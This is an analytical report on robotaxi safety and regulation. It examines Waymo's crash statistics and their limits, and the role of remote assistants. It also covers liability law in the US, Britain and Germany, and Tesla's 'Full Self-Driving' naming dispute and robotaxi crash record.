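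Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths and doesn't publish a separate rate for them. It relies partly on its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, where its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. The serious-injury total is probably better evidence, because it comes from real roads and the expected number is sixteen times larger than for deaths. By Waymo's criteria, however, its three serious crashes should include the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. A cautious car may prevent many of the crashes that a human driver in its place would have caused, but still be unable to escape a speeding driver behind it.

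### Would the cars do as well elsewhere, or without their staff?

Waymo's analysis covers surface streets in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. It includes almost no driving in snow and leaves out freeways, where California barred the cars in November because of how they behaved around roadworks. A very low crash rate on city streets therefore doesn't rule out a serious fault on another kind of road.

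Waymo argues that its cars must handle many of the difficult situations that people face, since otherwise they would crash more. That is reasonable for situations that occur regularly on these streets, such as another driver running a red light. It doesn't apply to a mountain road in January, because the record includes no driving there without a human at the wheel.

The software also changes constantly. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. The total could hide a recent decline in safety, but not a very large one. If the injury rate had doubled between April and June 2026, the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to about 79%, and it didn't. A fault introduced by an update a month ago could easily go unnoticed, especially if it affected only rare situations.

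Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Waymo's serious-injury rate is about 19 times lower than that of human drivers, and its rate for injuries of any kind is less than six times lower.

He also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because of the "human components behind the scenes". Remote assistants were on call throughout the 271.3 million miles, so the crash record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff. Waymo says remote assistance is "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely". The company has never published a crash rate for cars driving without it.

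The amount of help the staff give doesn't show how much of the safety record is due to them. To account for the whole improvement, they would have had to prevent 841 injury crashes, or about one every 320,000 miles. Waymo's staffing figures would allow them to give an answer every three miles. At that rate, only about one answer in 100,000 would have to prevent an injury crash.

How crashes happen is a better guide to whether the driving system or its remote assistants prevent them. When a child runs out from behind a parked car or someone drives through a red light, the car has a second or two to react. An assistant who needs several seconds to answer a question can't help with that, so most of the improvement at intersections must be due to the driving system. Assistants matter more for slower decisions, such as whether a road is closed or whether it is safe to pass a stopped vehicle. They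 can also make things worse, as when one wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that it wasn't facing a school bus with active signals.

The driving system is therefore probably responsible for most of the crash avoidance, but nobody outside Waymo can measure its share. Waymo could produce a better estimate by simulating the cars' past requests to staff as if nobody had answered, then reporting how often the car would have done something dangerous. If the car almost always just waited, that would mean the staff do more to keep the service running than to prevent crashes.

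### What a crash count leaves out

A car can drive dangerously without hitting anything. The Waymos that illegally passed school buses in Texas, or drove among road workers in California, would appear in the crash figures only if they had hit something or someone.

The absence of a crash is weak evidence that such driving is safe. Suppose that illegally passing a school bus injures a child once in every 1,000 times. A fleet that did it 20 times would have a 98% chance of injuring nobody. Its crash statistics could show no injuries for a long time, even though anyone watching could see that the driving was dangerous.

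Waymo's analysis also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If one of its cars stopped suddenly and a van swerved around it into a tree, the van driver's injury wouldn't be counted. Waymo has a fair reason for this, since police records don't list human-driven cars that caused a crash without being part of the collision. But the omission makes whichever kind of driver causes more such crashes look safer in the comparison, and there seem to be no figures on whether that is Waymo or human drivers.

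Delays to emergency crews are missing as well. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to an unofficial copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). The article says such events rarely appear in the federal data. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, the death wouldn't count against the car. Human drivers block ambulances too, and nobody records how often, so we can't calculate a percentage like the 82% for injuries. The best available evidence comes from reports by fire departments and emergency dispatchers, who have a good view of the problem but see only the cars that got in their way.

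## Who is the driver in law?

If a patient dies because a Waymo delayed an ambulance, or a Waymo hits a child while passing a school bus, a court may have to decide who pays, and a prosecutor whether anyone committed an offence. With an ordinary car, both would start with the person at the wheel. A driverless taxi has no such person, so some lawmakers have made the company behind the system responsible for the driving, while others have chosen the car's owner or the system itself.

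A person can be a car's legal driver while an automated system steers it. Under a 2017 German law, a person who switches on a "highly or fully automated" system remains the driver and must be ready to take over. A fully automated car therefore still needs a driver under German traffic law. A 2021 German law uses "autonomous" for cars that don't need one.

A Waymo's legal status under any set of rules depends on whether a car that works only in certain areas can qualify, whether remote staff may or must help it, and who is liable when it drives badly.

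### American federal law

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while the states have regulated drivers. This division works poorly when the driver is part of the vehicle. In November 2015 Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, asked NHTSA how to apply safety standards that mention a driver to a car without one. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. Its answer concerned vehicle equipment, though, and didn't settle who pays after a crash.

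Congress has never passed a law about automated driving safety. *Regulating Robotaxis*, by the law professors Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley, explains that NHTSA relies on a 1966 act that lets it investigate vehicles, seek recalls and set standards. No federal test decides whether a car is self-driving. A company that puts its system into a car certifies for itself that the car meets the ordinary standards. Waymo can do so because its cars still have steering wheels and pedals.

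Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from some federal safety standards. NHTSA granted one for demonstrations in August 2025, and Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas the next month. Federal exemptions are limited to a particular purpose or number of vehicles, and the usual commercial kind allows a maker up to 2,500 vehicles a year. An exemption allows a vehicle to lack equipment meant for a human driver, but it doesn't certify that the system drives as well as a human.

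NHTSA may soon make some exemptions unnecessary. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. These rules would be the bigger change, because until now NHTSA has mostly dealt with bad driving by automated systems through recalls, after something has gone wrong.

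The leading bill in Congress is the House's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would be the first federal statute on the safety of autonomous vehicles and the first to include the SAE levels. It covers Levels 3 to 5 "regardless of whether such system is limited to a specific operational design domain", so it would include a self-driving taxi that can only operate within a set area.

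Manufacturers would need a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. They would have to explain how the system recognises the edge of its domain, responds to school buses and emergency vehicles, and obeys traffic law. Waymo had trouble with all of these in 2026.

The bill doesn't define remote drivers or remote assistants. Its definition of fallback mentions only the system and a person in the driver's seat, so the bill has no category for a car that relies on a remote person when it fails. States could no longer ban the sale of a system that had a safety case, but meeting the federal requirements wouldn't protect a company from ordinary lawsuits.

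A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February despite union opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). But by June the full committee had passed a related motor vehicle bill without any major provisions on automated vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). Legislation on trucks had made more progress. According to the Office of Rep. Fong, provisions in the BUILD America 250 transport bill would override state laws requiring a human driver in Level 4 and 5 trucks. Those provisions also define "remote driver" and "remote assistance", following SAE International. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

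### California

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means regular service. Under the rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a company with ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage before moving on. It must also prepare a safety case.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows cars that can drive themselves only within a limited domain. The manufacturer must identify that domain and certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside it. If the domain that Waymo declared excluded active construction zones, its cars drove themselves through freeway construction zones when they were supposed to be incapable of doing so.

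The California DMV doesn't have to accept a company's own description of its product when deciding whether a car needs a permit. J3016 leaves it to the manufacturer to assign the level, but the DMV can consider demonstrations, reports from other agencies and news coverage, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the permit system by calling an automated driving system "driver assistance".

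California's 2012 statute defines the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. That could include a passenger who presses a button to start the ride. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, excludes such a passenger, who may summon a car and enter a destination but "does not engage the technology". The draft defines a "driver" as a person who controls the car when it is *not* in autonomous mode, so a Waymo that is driving itself has no driver under that definition.

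The draft also defines remote drivers, who need the right class of licence, and remote assistants. The DMV changed both definitions to match J3016 after the industry complained that an earlier version didn't. Under this wording, the person in Michigan who told a Waymo that it wasn't facing a school bus with active signals would be an assistant in California too. The DMV's 2026 rules set qualification and training standards for remote assistants as well as remote drivers.

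The rules also require a two-way communication link between the car and the company, so a car with no company to contact would be illegal in California, however well it drove.

The old rules gave police no one to ticket when a driverless car broke traffic law. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn at a drunk-driving checkpoint, but they could not issue a ticket because the car had no human driver. Officers can now send the manufacturer a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when a car appears to break traffic law while driving itself. A notice is an allegation rather than a fine, but the DMV can use what it learns about a company's driving when it decides whether to restrict a permit. Restrictions can include limits on fleet size, speed, location and the weather in which the cars operate.

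A robotaxi company in California must also show that it can pay a judgment of $5 million, whereas an ordinary driver there may carry as little as $30,000 of insurance for each person injured. In this respect, someone hit by a robotaxi is better off than someone hit by a driver with minimal insurance. They are more likely to have trouble proving that the company should pay than collecting the money.

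### Other American states

Arizona, where Waymo began its driverless service, requires much less. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, a company must give the state a plan for how police can deal with its vehicles and a written statement that the vehicles comply with various laws and can reach a safe stop. Arizona doesn't set its own safety standards for the systems, but under its statute the company can receive a traffic ticket.

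Florida treats the system as the operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is in the car. It requires a "remote human operator" to be physically in the United States and hold an American driving licence. This matters to Waymo, which carries passengers in Miami, Orlando and Tampa and employs about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines. Florida's definition covers a person who "engages or monitors" the vehicle from a distance, which is broader than J3016's remote driver. It is unclear whether an assistant who looks through a car's cameras for a few seconds to answer a question is monitoring it. Waymo could avoid the problem by sending all requests from Florida to its American staff.

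Washington, DC, may regulate remote staff more directly. A revised bill from November 2026 would let the city limit their hours, require them to have driving licences and set how many a company needs for each car, as Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. The bill uses the phrase "remote operators", so its effect on Waymo could also depend on how that term is defined.

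States also disagree about whether a remote person can be the legal driver. Susanna Gallun, an attorney at the University of Texas at Austin who tracks these laws, compares two states' laws in an interview with Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*. In Alabama, a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle is its operator under both traffic and criminal law, as if they were in the cab. In Texas, Gallun says, the law makes the automated system the operator, so "traditional driver-based liability disappears" and victims have to rely on claims about the product or the company.

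The Texas statute of 2017 seems narrower than that. It made the owner of the system the operator only for deciding whether the car had complied with traffic law. A court could fine the owner on that basis and still let an injured person sue somebody else for negligence. A further Texas law on automated vehicles took effect in 2026 (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Companies now need the state's authorisation to run driverless commercial services.

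### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to a legal definition of "self-driving". To pass the Act's test, a car must travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

Under this wording, an assistant who answers a car's question about a blocked road isn't waiting to intervene, so the car can still be travelling autonomously. An employee who watches the road with a finger on a kill switch is waiting to intervene, even if they never press it. The test is therefore useful for separating Koopman's "supervisor" from his "decider", but it doesn't establish whether either is driving.

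The government authorises a car for particular locations and circumstances, so a taxi that could drive only in central London could be self-driving in law. The Act has no higher category of "fully" self-driving for a car that can go anywhere.

Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. If the car may need a person to take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". They cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they must stay fit to drive and respond to requests to take control. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. If the car needs no such person, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A Waymo passenger in London would not be responsible for the driving.

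Someone injured by a self-driving car wouldn't have to prove that it was defective. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim if the car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, which leaves the technical argument to two companies that can afford experts.

The Act also controls marketing. Ministers can reserve particular terms for authorised vehicles. A business commits an offence if it uses those terms to sell other vehicles to consumers, or if its advertising is likely to confuse people about whether a car can safely drive itself. Companies can also be prosecuted for giving the government false safety information or leaving out something important. This could cover omissions like Cruise's failure to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

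Most of this isn't yet in operation. The consultation on the safety principles, including the "careful and competent" standard, closed only in September 2026, and the government has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

### Germany and the United Nations

Germany's 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles to drive without anyone at the wheel, but only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Even a Level 5 car would therefore be limited to an approved area.

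Every such vehicle must also have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely and may propose a manoeuvre. If the supervisor approves it, the car carries it out. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly and isn't its driver.

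This is much like what Waymo's assistants do, except that German law names the role and attaches duties to it. It also fits Koopman's point that a person who makes decisions for a car should have to make them carefully. The law requires this care without treating the person as the driver.

Under German law, a car's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs it, is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless. This rule applies to both ordinary and autonomous cars. For autonomous cars, the law doubles the maximum total payment for deaths and injuries to €10 million and requires the keeper's insurance to cover the technical supervisor too. The keeper can still sue the manufacturer if the system was defective.

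International law once seemed to be an obstacle to self-driving cars. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that Germany and Britain have joined but the United States hasn't, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 treats this requirement as satisfied while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules. The treaty doesn't specify who should be liable.

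A separate United Nations regulation would cover how countries approve automated driving systems. The British government still described it as planned in June 2026. Under its drafts, manufacturers would have to present a safety case and undergo audits, and each system would be assessed within its stated domain. Countries would keep their own liability rules.

Governments may also interpret the same agreement differently. *Regulating Robotaxis* cites a 2022 UN resolution on the need to "take into account the relevant scientific evidence" when introducing new road technology. American and European delegates both supported that sentence, but the Americans understood it to mean that regulation should come after evidence from real roads, while the Europeans thought it meant that regulation should come first.

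### How the rules compare

| Place | Can a car limited to certain areas qualify? | Remote human help | Who answers for the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Yes, as there is no federal test | No specific rules | The manufacturer, through recalls; state law decides who pays victims |
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | Yes | Not defined | As now, with ordinary lawsuits preserved |
| California | Yes, and the car must be unable to drive itself elsewhere | Advice allowed; a link to staff required | The manufacturer receives notices and must be able to pay |
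| Arizona | Yes | No requirement in the main conditions | The company can receive tickets |
| Florida | Yes | Allowed; remote operators must be in the US | The system is the operator for traffic law |
| Britain (not fully in force) | Yes, for authorised places and conditions | Advice allowed; a licensed operator required if there is no user-in-charge | The authorised company; the insurer pays victims first |
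| Germany | Yes, in approved areas only | Required | The keeper pays, regardless of fault |

None of these places requires a car to be able to drive everywhere, but California, Britain and Germany do require human support for driverless taxis. A company that removed this support to call its cars fully self-driving would lose the right to run them there. These lawmakers seem to regard remote staff as a safeguard rather than a sign that the technology is unfinished.

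### A defective product or a careless driver?

The places differ most over liability, and in the United States the argument is about which kind of lawsuit an injured person can bring.

When a human driver runs a red light and hits someone, the victim can sue for negligence. They have to show that the driver owed them a duty of care, failed to drive as a reasonable person would, and so caused the injury. The evidence may be as simple as a witness who saw the light.

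If a computer-driven car runs a red light and injures someone, the obvious claim is product liability, which requires the victim to show that the product was defective. For software, this usually means a defect in the design, and many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. That can take experts, access to the company's records and a long argument about how the system works. If the injury cost the victim $60,000 and the experts would cost $300,000, few lawyers would take the case, even if the car had plainly run the light.

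Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose treating the "computer driver" as if it owed other people the same duty of care as a human driver. If a car did something that would be negligent if a person did it, the manufacturer would be liable, and nobody would have to find the fault in the software. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman argues that the industry has campaigned for state laws that make owners, fleet operators or the computer, rather than manufacturers, responsible. He calls an Oklahoma law that makes the computer responsible "laughable", because a computer can't be held accountable for anything.

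Gallun points out that negligence is difficult to apply to software because the law developed around human conduct, and courts have no settled idea of what "reasonable automated driving" means. Widen and Koopman propose keeping the human standard, since a jury that can decide whether a person should have stopped for a school bus can decide the same thing about a Waymo.

The human standard is too lenient in some cases, though. A computer with sensors on every side might avoid a crash that no person could. If it failed because of a programming mistake, it would still have driven as well as a reasonable human, so the victim would lose a negligence case. A product liability claim might succeed, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of claim.

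A person who has driven perfectly for 30 years still has to pay if they run a red light and hit someone. The same reasoning would apply to a company that objected to paying as if it were careless when its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The company's good record would already save it money, because a fleet with few crashes would also have few claims.

Koopman overstates the problem when he writes that companies are "immune" to negligence lawsuits. A company can be negligent in its own right, for example by training its staff badly or by putting cars back on freeways before fixing a known fault. In 2018 a motorcyclist named Oscar Nilsson also sued General Motors over the driving itself, claiming that one of Cruise's test cars had driven negligently in a collision with him in San Francisco. In its reply, General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care. The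 two sides settled, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

Another option is for companies to volunteer to be the legal driver. *Regulating Robotaxis* treats the developer of the driving system as the vehicle's driver and adds that, in a sense, every robotaxi in a company's fleet has the same driver. It cites a model statute under which a qualified company declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain vehicles. This seems simplest for a taxi fleet, because the same company usually develops the system, employs the remote staff and decides where the cars go. It would be more complicated for privately owned cars, whose owners might skip repairs or ignore a dirty sensor.

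In earlier work, Wansley went further and proposed that these companies should pay for crashes in which their vehicles touch another vehicle, a person or property, even if somebody else was at fault. Waymo might then have to pay for the fatal crash in San Francisco in which a speeding driver hit its stationary car. Wansley wants to give companies a reason to prevent every crash they can, including those that other people start, though making them pay in such cases looks unfair. Victims would also avoid an argument about fault.

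### When a remote assistant makes the mistake

Remote assistants make it harder to say who the driver is, because they can make a mistake without steering the car. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus. Nobody was hurt, but if the car had hit a child, the family could have tried to sue several parties.

They could claim that the assistant was negligent. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the company would normally pay. Gallun says this doctrine would traditionally cover a remote operator as it does a driver, but that statutes naming the system as the driver leave remote assistance in a "gray zone". The claim would also be harder to bring if the assistant worked for a contractor, especially one overseas.

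Koopman uses a thought experiment to argue that a remote assistant must be responsible. A shuttle follows a fixed track on a public road, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The company moves the driver to an office, then replaces the pedals with two buttons marked "stop" and "go". It then automates the decisions but has the person watch for mistakes. As the system improves, the person stops watching and sees the road only when the system asks whether a light is green. Investigators later discover that the answer passes through machine-learning software before the shuttle moves. Finally, the company changes the person's title from "remote operator" to "remote assistant" and announces that the person doesn't drive.

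Koopman is surely right that the new title can't end the person's responsibility, since nothing about the shuttle changes at the last step. It is less clear that the person is a driver at every step, because at an earlier one they stop watching the road and can no longer brake for a child who runs out. Their duty should match what they can see and do, so it would be unfair to blame them for not braking, but fair to blame them for calling a red light green.

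A remote assistant's duty to take care when answering a car's questions doesn't depend on calling the assistant a driver. American courts have faced a similar problem when one motorist waves another across a lane of traffic and a third car hits the one crossing. Some courts have held that the motorist who waved had a duty to take care, even though they weren't driving the other car, while others have put all the responsibility on the driver who crossed. If anything, a remote assistant has a stronger duty than the motorist who waved, since answering the car's questions is their job and the car may have no other way to find out.

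Making assistants legal drivers could also harm the wrong people. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators criticised both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person, who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, a "moral crumple zone". Koopman wants companies to be accountable, but under a law like Alabama's the assistant could face criminal charges as well. Making companies liable for their assistants' mistakes would compensate victims without that risk.

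The family could also sue Waymo directly, arguing that it was negligent to let one person's answer send a car past what might be a school bus, or that the system was defective because it accepted the answer. Waymo would probably respond to a claim about the system by blaming the assistant's carelessness, and to a claim about the assistant by insisting that the system was always in charge of the driving. Koopman fears that these defences will leave victims unable to win either claim.

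The liability gap is mostly an American problem. If a driverless taxi hit a child in Berlin, its keeper would be liable whether the cause was a software fault or a supervisor's bad decision. In London, once the British scheme is running, the insurer would pay and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Austin, the family might spend years finding out what caused the crash.

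## What did Tesla's use of the name "Full Self-Driving" show?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, or FSD, can steer, brake, change lanes and make turns on most roads, while a Waymo stays within its service areas. But a Waymo needs nobody at the wheel, and in a customer's Tesla somebody must watch the road all the time and be ready to take over. That makes FSD a Level 2 system, like General Motors' Super Cruise.

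Full Self-Driving is also popular. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that it had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. More than three quarters of the new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription, and nine European Union countries had approved the system.

Tesla's name for the system is close to accurate if "full" refers to where a car can drive, as it does in J3016's name for Level 5, but it is wrong if "full" means that the car doesn't need a person to watch the road, as Waymo uses the word.

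### From a future capability to "(Supervised)"

Tesla introduced the name Autopilot in 2014. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, and it let buyers pay in advance for the software. The name "Full Self-Driving Capability" therefore originally described what the cars were supposed to be able to do later.

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version that could drive on city streets. It opened this version to every North American buyer of the option in November 2022. In 2024, the company changed the name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

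Some early buyers are still waiting for what they paid for. Shareholders' most popular questions for Tesla's October 2026 earnings call included one about upgrades for cars with an older computer, known as HW3. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla skipped it.

### California's case against the names

The California DMV accused Tesla of advertising its driver assistance as if it amounted to autonomous driving. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the accusations to November 2023. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) dates them to 2022, so the later date may refer to an amended version.

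The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's marketing claim, used since May 2021, that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV maintained that cars with these features couldn't drive autonomously when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't in December 2025.

Tesla had two main defences at the five-day hearing in July 2025. Its lawyer argued that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars need supervision. Tesla also pointed out that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek (2026).

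The second defence might justify a lighter penalty, since a regulator that objects to a name should do so promptly, but it doesn't make the name more accurate. The first defence is stronger, because a buyer who read the warnings would have known to watch the road. But the same marketing also described a driver with nothing to do. A reader could reconcile the warnings with this description only by noticing that "designed to be able to" referred to the future.

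The judge sided with the DMV in a proposed decision on 20 November 2025. He or she wrote, as quoted by Electrek, that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California.

On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. It didn't ask for another change to "Full Self-Driving", because Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension would take effect (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

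Tesla complied with the ruling but asked a California court to overturn it. In its complaint, dated 13 February, Tesla said the ruling had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. It argues that the DMV never proved that consumers had been misled.

Britain's 2024 Act would avoid some of this argument by letting ministers reserve particular terms for cars that have passed its self-driving test.

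### Do such names mislead drivers?

IIHS, the insurers' research body, tested the names of five Level 2 systems in a 2019 survey of about 2,000 American drivers. It told drivers a system's name but not its maker, and asked what would be safe to do while using it. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, about twice the share for the other names.

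Since people were given only the name, the survey is good evidence that "Autopilot" leads people to think the system can do more than it can. Some had surely heard of Tesla's cars, though, and most had never used the system. Owners also have a manual, on-screen warnings and some experience of the car's mistakes.

Some drivers seem to overestimate these systems even after using them regularly. In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, and 53% of those with Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Super Cruise had the highest share even though its name is the least suggestive of the three. That may be because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may influence them more than the name does.

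The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety ran an experiment in 2020 that comes closer to isolating the cause. It introduced 90 people to the same system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do. But the foundation also varied the training, emphasising the system's abilities to one group and its limits to the other, so the difference can't be attributed to the name alone.

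These studies support the DMV's view that such names can mislead, but they don't show how many Tesla customers were misled. None of them tested "Full Self-Driving", which is a stronger claim than "Autopilot", or measured whether a name causes crashes.

### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla's taxis use a modified version of the same software. When the service began in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in every car as a safety monitor. Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, at first from a few cars. Staff in other vehicles followed some of those cars, and it isn't clear whether they still follow any.

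The service then grew quickly:

- In April Tesla launched driverless rides in Dallas and Houston (OECD's *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston* (2026)).
- In May Texas authorised its driverless service under the state's new law, which lets companies certify for themselves that their cars are at Level 4 (OECD's *Tesla Receives Approval to Deploy Fully Autonomous Robotaxis in Texas* (2026)).
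- In July it was expanding to Orlando and Tampa, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.
- By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).
- On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals.

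From 11 November, the Model Y taxis in Dallas ran day and night with nobody in the driver's seat, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). At the start of December, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

In California, by contrast, Tesla's rides in the San Francisco Bay Area had human drivers, and as of February the company hadn't applied for a permit to run without them, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). In late November Tesla still couldn't offer paid driverless rides in the state, while Waymo and Zoox could.

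The size of the driverless fleet is hard to determine. Tesla had 1,507 automated vehicles registered in Texas on 17 November, compared with Waymo's 1,321. But IT之家 notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. By the end of the month, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs alone, and riders had spotted 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 taxis in the whole fleet.

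Mileage is a better guide to how much the cars are used. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor. Musk declared victory over Waymo, which had averaged 406,000 miles a week there. Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Across the country, Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's best weekly total of 558,000.

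On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but did not make clear whether that included miles with a monitor on board. Its driverless total was about 3.1 million on 18 October. At that week's pace, the total would have reached only about 6.7 million by 2 December, so either the service kept growing fast or the 10 million includes supervised driving.

The taxis also have a geofence, though Musk has argued that a system with a geofence isn't a general solution to driving. In early December Tesla was extending its Austin service area to two northern suburbs, Round Rock and Cedar Park, much as Waymo has added suburbs to its own.

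On a separate legal question, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and set a 30 October deadline for answers.

### Their crash record

Tesla's robotaxis had a poor early record. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL calculates that this was one every 57,000 miles, compared with about one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, including crashes not reported to police. The estimate for humans is rough, but the taxis crashed this often even with an employee on board to prevent crashes.

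Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes of driverless taxis in NHTSA's data from May to September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. It argues that crashes were growing faster than mileage, but this seems to be wrong for the driverless cars. Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without monitors by late July, just over a million by 3 September (James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and almost two million by the end of that month. That is roughly one crash every 42,000 miles up to July, one every 70,000 in August and one every 170,000 in September. With so few crashes, and perhaps some late reports, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the figures don't show the cars becoming less safe.

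Many of these crashes were minor. The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four of those crashes happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 5 mph (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*). The two that injured somebody happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

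Injuries are a better basis for comparison, as they are for Waymo. In July, Tesla's head of AI cited 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents". That was very little evidence, because an ordinary driver would have about a 35% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, based on the human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles that Live in the Future uses. Tesla would need about 1.08 million miles without an injury to show, at the usual 95% standard, that its cars were safer.

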